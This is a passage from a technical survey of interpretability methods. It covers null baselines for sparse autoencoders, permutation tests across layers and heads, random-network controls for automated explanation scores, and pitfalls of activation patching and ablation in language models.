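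A subspace comparison needs its own null baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, 400 random directions capture about 10% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. A dictionary with 4,096 linearly independent latents spans the whole space, so agreement is automatic. The comparison is therefore informative only for small groups of latents.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same initialization. The survey also covers Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who examined a type of dictionary with a reputation for stability. Its runs all used the same deterministic initialization, so their dictionaries were identical before training. With independent initializations, the method had no stability advantage. Measuring agreement before training would reveal the shared initialization. Stability also depends on the training objective. The survey reports that dictionaries trained only to preserve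 the model's final output differed between seeds, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable.

### Why a reproducible latent may still be wrong

Training runs with different seeds share an objective, so they can all produce the same error. One example is absorption, in which the latent for a general concept fails to activate whenever a more specific latent is active.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with direction w₁ and "is the word *short*" with a perpendicular direction w₂. An accurate dictionary uses two latents for "short", one for each direction. An alternative, called absorption, keeps the first latent inactive on "short" and gives the second the direction w₁ + w₂. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent for "short". If "short" makes up 10% of the S-words, the average number of active latents per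 S-word falls from 1.1 to 1.0. The usual training objective penalizes latent activity, so the less accurate dictionary has a lower loss. The example compares only two solutions, so it does not prove that absorption is optimal.

Shi and colleagues describe a similar case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S detected them well overall (F1 score 0.81) but did not activate on "short". Removing a separate latent for "short" lowered the correct first letter's logit by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Checking the general latent on every word that should activate it would reveal this error, but a seed test could not if every run learned the same two latents.

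The training objective can also favor splitting one concept among many latents. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of penalties. Finding more latents, even reproducible ones, is therefore not evidence that the model represents more concepts.

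### The best of many layers or heads

Reporting only the best of many results makes chance findings look stronger. Suppose a model has 28 layers, none of which contains the concept, and each layer's AUROC varies independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest deviation from 0.5 then averages about 0.07, and at least one layer deviates by more than two standard deviations 73% of the time. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, the threshold for a deviation has to be about 0.09.

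Neighboring layers are correlated, so the number of independent attempts is usually smaller than the number of layers. Noël estimated that the models in Chaudhary and colleagues' study of evaluation awareness have between 4 and 44.5 effectively independent layers. With four such layers, the average largest deviation in the example would be 0.04.

As with the product reviews, the remedy is to compare the best real score with the best scores from shuffled labels. This max-statistic permutation test applies each shuffle of the labels to every layer, which preserves the correlations between layers without having to estimate them. A layer passes if its real score exceeds the 95th percentile of the best shuffled scores.

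Aamir and Bin Adil used this test when they searched up to 1,920 attention heads per model for a signal that the model would abandon a correct answer. If the nulls were normally distributed, about 44 of 1,920 heads would score at least two standard deviations above their own null's mean by chance. They used 200 permutations and shuffled labels only within each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not create a signal. Individual heads had strong signals only to the extent that the residual stream did, which is evidence against a strong signal that only the heads contain.

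The individual heads had heavy-tailed nulls, meaning that extreme scores were more common than under a normal distribution, so a threshold that Aamir and Bin Adil had carried over from a scan of about 30 layers rejected real signals. This is probably because such a threshold adds a multiple of the null's standard deviation to its mean, and a few extreme shuffles can inflate that standard deviation. The permutation test doesn't assume a shape for the null, but heads with unusually variable scores can produce most of the maxima and hide weaker signals in other heads. With 200 permutations, the 95th percentile also depends on only the ten largest maxima.

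Even with a fixed seed, the thresholds varied by up to 0.02 between runs because the program processed the questions in a different order each time. Sorting the questions removed this variation.

### Peak layers that move under resampling

Passing a max-statistic test shows that at least one layer contains a signal, but not which layer is best. If ten neighboring layers have true scores within 0.005 of each other and each estimate has independent noise of 0.02, the highest estimate could come from almost any of them.

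The best layer for detecting evaluation awareness varies with the sample of test items, which undermines Manek's claim that it shifts with model size. The published best layers ranged from 2% to 100% of a model's depth. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the model's depth, or about 7 layers in a 28-layer model, and across 83% in the worst case. Depending on the model, between 1 and 11 different layers ranked best across the resamples. The best layer may still depend on model size. The resampling did not vary the prompt wording, which could move the best layer further.

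A better report gives the score at every layer and the share of resamples in which each layer scored highest. It can also list all layers whose scores are within one standard error of the best, as Sadeghi and Becker did for values of λ. If a study needs a single layer, the researcher should choose it on one part of the data and report its score on another.

Rules for narrowing the search also need to be tested on held-out data. An earlier version of Noël's paper recommended leaving out the first and last layers, partly because doing so had seemed to improve the comparison between models. On prompts that had not been used to make that decision, the estimated change in the generalizability coefficient ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

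## Feature explanations and sparse autoencoder scores that random baselines match

A result can be reproducible without revealing anything about what a network has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced a classification most. The team randomized a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and found that some popular methods kept producing nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the outlines of objects. Such maps cannot explain what the trained weights do, because they hardly depend on those weights.

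Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a similar problem with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Researchers often interpret a coordinate by reading the sentences on which its value is highest. Annotators found patterns in these top sentences about as often for random directions as for BERT's own coordinates. They found far fewer patterns in randomly chosen sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common, even for random directions. This happens because similar sentences have similar activations, so any direction tends to rank groups of similar sentences together, and its top sentences come mostly from one or two groups. The same coordinate could also seem to represent different concepts in different datasets.

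### From activations to an explanation score

Researchers now explain sparse autoencoder latents in much the same way, with language models in place of annotators:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations from one layer.
2. Run text through the model and collect the passages on which a latent is most active.
3. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, which describes what they have in common.
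4. Give the explanation and some new passages to another language model, the scorer, which predicts where the latent is active.

Automated explanation is cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Every step can succeed without any learned structure. A large dictionary can reconstruct activations from directions unrelated to the model's features. The top passages will resemble each other even for a random direction. The explainer is given only the strongest activations, so its explanation can miss whatever else activates the latent. Scoring is easiest when the latent activates on a single word, because it then only requires checking for that word.

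A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the score depends on both the quality of the explanation and the interpretability of the latent. A latent with a clear meaning may score low because the explainer failed to notice that meaning.

### Explanations that are too broad

Suppose a latent is active on texts about dogs, which make up 0.1% of the data, and the explanation is "animals", which fits 1% of the data. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the scorer marks every dog text as active and wrongly marks only about 0.9% of the others, so its accuracy is 99.5%. In ordinary text, however, the latent would be inactive on nine out of ten passages that fit the explanation, and the F1 score would be 0.18.

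*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for this kind of error, starting with correct labels for which inputs contain a neuron's concept. One test randomly removed half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other doubled the number of positive labels by adding random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

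When the labels were too broad, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of real neurons and AUROC fell for 59%. A test with half active and half inactive texts measures balanced accuracy. This happens because doubling the number of inputs that a perfect explanation labels as active lowers balanced accuracy by only about p/2, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. The same change lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rarely the neuron is active. Correlation also failed when half of the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and the rest were random, a sampling method commonly used to save money.

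A metric that fails can still be informative. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones for neurons with known concepts. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a random sample of inputs and 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs.

Switching to F1 does not help if the test contains too few inactive texts. A scorer that gets all 50 inactive texts right could still have a true error rate of about 6% on such texts. At that rate, if a latent is active on 0.1% of texts, only about 1 in 60 passages that fit the explanation would activate it.

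### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The randomized-weight test from 2018 also works for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Transformer blocks | Token embeddings |
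|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Starting point | Original values before training | Original values before training |
| Fully re-randomized | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | The same kind of noise |
| Re-randomized blocks | The same kind of noise | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token |

The scorer received passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the explanation. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control was near chance. The random networks' explained variance and cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions were also mostly closer to the trained model's values than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random networks had noticeably lower explanation scores.

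The comparison could not include the increase in a model's loss when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replace its activations, because a random network predicts text too poorly for that increase to be meaningful.

What did separate the networks was the range of tokens on which each latent was active. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages. The entropy is

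H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth. In random networks it stayed low, which means that their latents kept tracking one or a few tokens.

The control had the highest entropy, and its latents responded to many tokens in no describable pattern, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score, so the two measures together are more informative than either average alone.

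Some of the explanations were also poor. At layer 28 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with re-randomized blocks, one latent activated on the token "lat" in all of its top passages, as in "latimes" and "superlativeness". But the explainer described it as nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts". In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a separate category for cases where the explainer misses a shared piece of spelling. People use their system to compare explanations written by several language models and tell a bad explanation from a latent with no coherent pattern.

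### How token statistics survive random weights

The token's embedding remains in the residual stream even when the blocks are random. Multiplying by a random matrix also preserves sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then Wx = (WD)z, so the same sparse z describes the output with dictionary WD instead of D.

An autoencoder can assign latents to individual tokens even when the embeddings are random, as long as each token always gets the same embedding. The dictionaries had 64 latents for each coordinate of the residual stream. That gave 262,144 latents for the largest model, about five for every token in the vocabulary, but only 32,768 for the smallest, fewer than one per token. Having so few latents may partly explain why the random networks scored worse at the smallest size, though Heap and colleagues did not test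 this directly.

Random networks may also create some of the apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP and found that an autoencoder could encode the output almost as sparsely as it encoded the MLP's output for truly sparse inputs. They leave open which mechanism matters more in a full transformer.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper's first version, several commenters accepted the result but blamed the evaluation rather than the autoencoders. One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to explain. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar test on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version had many single-token latents, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Explanation scores separated the trained version of that small model from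 the random one, which fits the trend with model size in Pythia.

Other measures can separate trained from random networks in larger models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for concepts in the raw coordinates of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and random ones scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that pass through the random layers. A score of 0.65 on this test is therefore not evidence of learning.

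### Good reconstruction without the true features

A randomized network shows what the data and architecture contribute, but testing whether an autoencoder recovers the right features requires data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

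The experiment compared four types of autoencoder. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries at once. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

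In a more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

These percentages weight every feature equally, but the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Given the distribution of frequencies, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The three weaker types therefore captured a much larger share of feature occurrences than "7 to 9%" suggests. However, they missed the rare features, which is a problem for anyone searching for a rare but dangerous behavior.

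The setup is also hard for a simple encoder. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference would make roughly 50 inactive features look as strong as a typical active one. TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the task is possible in that case, but its success did not carry over to language models, where it had no special advantage over random baselines.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) present *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic test with correlated and hierarchical features. They describe it as a lower bound, because an autoencoder that fails when the features are linear directions is unlikely to work on a real model. They found that one type of autoencoder, which selects its latents one after another, improved its reconstructions by using interference between features without learning the features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder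 Reproducibility* reports that reconstruction can also appear to have converged before the learned directions match across random seeds.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by restricting what parts of the autoencoder could learn. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. The "frozen decoder" baseline keeps every direction at its random starting value. The "frozen encoder" keeps the encoder weights random and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at or above 0.8.

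The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy comes from a classifier that uses only the best latent for each concept. Causal editing changes some latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
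|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The explanation score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. The paper's conclusion that its baselines "match" trained autoencoders on all four measures depends on taking the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on the other three. No single baseline matches on all four, and the fully frozen ones explain far less variance than trained autoencoders.

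The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature if the rest of it points along that feature. A typical chance cosine in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough for good scores. Stronger evidence for their view is that tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, though a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature under the tighter limit.

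The baseline for the causal editing score is about 0.5, not 0, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, and an edit that does nothing still preserves the others. In the two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485. The similar scores of trained and frozen dictionaries in these settings therefore mean that the test detected little in any of them.

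Across all settings, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds each, the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

A probing accuracy of 0.69 is not evidence that a dictionary's directions are meaningful, because random directions reached it. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. But the SAE with the frozen decoder still had a trained encoder, so training could have shaped when its latents activate even though their directions were random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

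### An audit of the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of autoencoder tests. In one part of the audit, Chanin damaged a public Gemma-2-2B autoencoder in two ways. The first was to shuffle the decoder, so each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. The second was to replace the weights with random ones and adjust the threshold to keep the same number of latents active.

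| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing, 5 datasets in full version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets in full version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

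The explanation score and both probing measures depend only on when latents are active, so shuffling the latents' directions leaves them unchanged. These scores therefore cannot show that a latent's direction represents the concept in its explanation. This also helps explain why freezing the decoder lowers them so little.

Fully random weights lowered every score by much more than the noise. This qualifies the results with frozen parts, since the usual measures do distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that has learned almost nothing. But the random autoencoder still had an explanation score of 0.69, which would look respectable to anyone who compared it only with the chance level of 0.5. Its margin above chance was about two thirds of the original autoencoder's.

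The audit's main experiments found that two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, should not be used. The first trains a biased probe, for example on data where all the doctors are male, then removes the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work. Both scores fell as autoencoders trained, at least when the test removed 500 latents.

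Chanin also used synthetic data to compare 35 autoencoders with a perfect dictionary. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 on spurious correlation removal at the metric's standard setting. Targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the autoencoders' directions matched the true features. Probing scores had correlations of up to 0.87. But on simple features, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on probing, while the average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore easier to identify bad dictionaries with probing than to rank good ones. The explanation score needs real text, so Chanin could not check it this way.

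Noise is a further problem for small comparisons. Chanin reran each measure five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable:

minimum difference = 3.93 × standard deviation between runs.

This came to 0.016 for the explanation score and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, where the average score was only 0.094. Differences between training runs add to this. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish four similar autoencoder designs with three training runs each, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

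Dropping the two failed measures leaves only one, causal editing, whose scores changed when the decoder was shuffled. SAEBench has causal editing datasets for only one model, Gemma-2-2B. Better tests of directions would have to replace the two that failed.

### Choosing a baseline for the claim

A researcher who claims that a latent reflects what a language model learned should train a second autoencoder, with the same data and settings, on a randomized copy of the model. Comparing a randomized copy that keeps the trained embeddings with one that doesn't shows how much of the score comes from similarities between words. Comparing latents with similar token entropy is fairer than comparing average scores, because latents that activate on a single token can dominate an average.

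The frozen dictionaries are the relevant comparison for a claim that training the autoencoder found meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three on the same data with several seeds and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The fully random autoencoder from Chanin's audit is a useful addition because all three frozen dictionary baselines still learn something. A new type of autoencoder should also recover known features, including rare ones, in synthetic data before anyone interprets its results on a language model.

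The passages used to test an individual explanation should cover the full range from weak to strong activation, come from more than one dataset, and include enough inactive passages to show whether the explanation is too broad. If the researcher includes extra active passages to save money, the precision calculation should correct for how rare active passages are in ordinary text.

Principal components, clusters of activations, single neurons and random directions can serve as simple baselines in the same pipeline, because each gives a list of top passages that an explainer can describe. If clusters score as well as latents, the score may only reflect that similar texts have similar activations. The units being compared should be active about equally often. A principal component is nonzero on almost every input, so the researcher should count it as active only above a threshold that makes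 it active as rarely as a typical latent.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters. Neurons in a model that allows only a few to be active at once had an explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a small ordinary model and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The comparison with the same-width model is good evidence that sparsity, rather than width, made the neurons easier to explain. An untrained copy of the sparse model would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity alone and how much from training.

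For a practical task, the baseline should be the simplest method that does the same job. Chanin cites studies in which logistic regression outperformed probes on autoencoder latents, and prompting and difference-of-means directions outperformed autoencoders at steering. A dictionary could beat every random baseline and still do worse than simpler methods on those tasks. It could also contain accurately described latents that the network never uses, as Shi and colleagues point out, and only an intervention can test for that.

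## Interventions that change behavior for the wrong reason

Patching, ablation and steering put the model into an artificial state, where it may work differently than it normally does. The output can change because the intervention activated a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, or because it damaged the model.

### A successful patch along a disconnected direction

To patch a single direction v of length 1, a researcher runs the model on a source input and a base input, at positions with the same role, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along v:

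h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

If the output changes to what the source would have produced, the usual conclusion is that the model stores the relevant variable along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small network in which that conclusion is doubtful. It turns an input x into three hidden units and then into an output:

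h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals the input x. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ can affect the output but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The input reaches the output through h₃.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by 4/√2 along v. Adding 4/√2 times v to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source output, even though the patch didn't change h₃. Patching h₁ alone, h₂ alone, or both units completely would leave the output at 1. Patching along v works only because it adds half of the difference in h₁ to h₂.

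### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John that the best-known circuit completes. They wanted to patch in the order of the names so that the model would name John, the giver of the drink, instead of Mary, the recipient. To find the directions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired.

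One search covered the hidden units of the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. These 3,072 units affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space are disconnected, like h₁. The other search covered the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two names have equal logits on average.

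| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction had no such problem. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which a learned mechanism inside the MLP cannot explain.

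In GPT-2 XL, patching directions in MLP blocks could change a recalled fact and, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when the patch covered only the connected part of the direction or the whole MLP activation. Each of these patches corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

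### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that variation in the data normally extends into directions that the next layer ignores, so a good description of how a network represents something can include a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues' main example is h₃, which everyone accepts as a real carrier of the signal. The only connected direction in the small network is (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part transfers just 20% of the effect, so h₃ would count as illusory. But if the part is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code, the patch transfers 100%, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. The suspicious direction also gives 100%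 after rescaling, because its connected part differs from that of h₃ only in length. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, though it can be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding no structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects of this size would reliably change the answer. The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each of those directions to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may mean only "give the other answer". The experiments on names used new names and sentence templates for testing.

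The two teams largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The teams still disagree about how to describe a patch that works when patching the whole component does not. The MLP could contain two real signals that cancel. In the small network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, exactly offsetting the increase from patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but consider such exact cancellation unlikely to be common.

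### When part of an activation has more effect than all of it

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit change in each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

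(g·d)(d·Δ).

Across a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output back. The largest effect that any direction can have is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|).

In the three-unit network, g is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4). Patching all three units raises the output by 4, but patching only along the best single direction raises it by 8.3.

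Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the patch's effect grows, so it tends to find directions with larger effects than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Across 14 models, the median DAS effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as this reference effect. When they trained DAS to match the reference instead, from the same starting directions, the median difference was 3%. Deeper inside six small models, ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Much of the excess came from directions that made later positions attend more to the patched position.

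A direction can be real even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. This was true of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 (140.7% compared with 123.6%), for which Makelov and colleagues had good separate evidence. But such an excess means the size of a learned effect is poor evidence of how cleanly a direction isolates a concept. The whole-activation patch also has a limitation: it measures only a net effect, so it would miss two real signals that cancel.

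### Activations outside the normal range

After the patch in the three-unit network, h₂ is 2, a value it never has on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily interventions produce activations that real inputs don't. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper reports that activations departed from their usual distribution under three common methods: patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and DAS.

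A patched activation that differs from normal ones is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that the model would not otherwise perform. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty to DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model that kept patched activations closer to normal ones. The patches worked as well as before, so the abnormal part had not been necessary for their success.

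*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, checks for abnormal activations automatically. It computes the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. By default it flags values above 2. But a perfectly ordinary activation from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions has a distance of about √d, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. A better threshold would come from the distances of normal activations that the researcher did not use to estimate μ and Σ. The library also labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it has at least 10% of the original effect, although a patch through the model's usual route would have a large effect too.

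### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice of value changes what the experiment measures. Suppose an attention head adds 10 + s to one coordinate, where s is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. On a singular sentence, setting the head's output to zero lowers the coordinate by 11. Using the average output lowers it by 1, and using the output from a plural sentence lowers it by 2.

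Zero ablation tests whether the model needs any of the head's output, including the constant 10 that later layers may depend on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the part of the output that is specific to this input. This difference is why zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B damaged the model but replacing them with their means did not. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another input, so it tests whether the difference between the two inputs matters. It can add evidence for the wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

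The choice also affects scores for circuits. A common score, in the form given by *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the full model's performance, m(C) is its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is its performance with everything ablated. The replacement value enters both m(C) and m(∅).

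Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that the ablation method can change faithfulness scores substantially. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test its own findings under several replacement rules. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampled values to select circuits for a task about Python documentation. Under mean ablation instead, two of these circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood a change of rule generally kept most of the network, so fewer replacement values could interfere.

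A circuit can also score well because the ablation test is easy to pass. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), patching in values from other inputs made good scores much easier to reach, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits, though the paper notes that it can also take a model outside its normal range and remove variation the model needs. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that keeping only a comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved Llama-3B's accuracy well in several languages, yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. Other heads may have been redundant with the comparison set, or zeroing them may have removed interference.

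Redundancy can hide a component that the model uses. When one attention head is ablated, a backup head may compensate, so the output hardly changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests methods for identifying known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros and 0.753 when it was replaced with its mean. A method that ablates heads in combination scored 0.941 to 0.974 across four replacement rules.

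The choice of ablation rule does not always change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had learned from examples in the prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the ablation used zeros, means or values matched to each problem. Agreement between rules makes a result much more convincing, so a study should report results under at least two rules and use the same rules for every circuit it compares.

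### Outcomes that are already at their limit

An intervention can have a real effect that barely changes the measured outcome. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a patch lowers z by 1. If z starts at 0, the probability falls by 0.23, but if z starts at 5, it falls by only 0.011, from 0.993 to 0.982. With 20 replies sampled before the patch and 20 after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035, so the measured effect can have the wrong sign.

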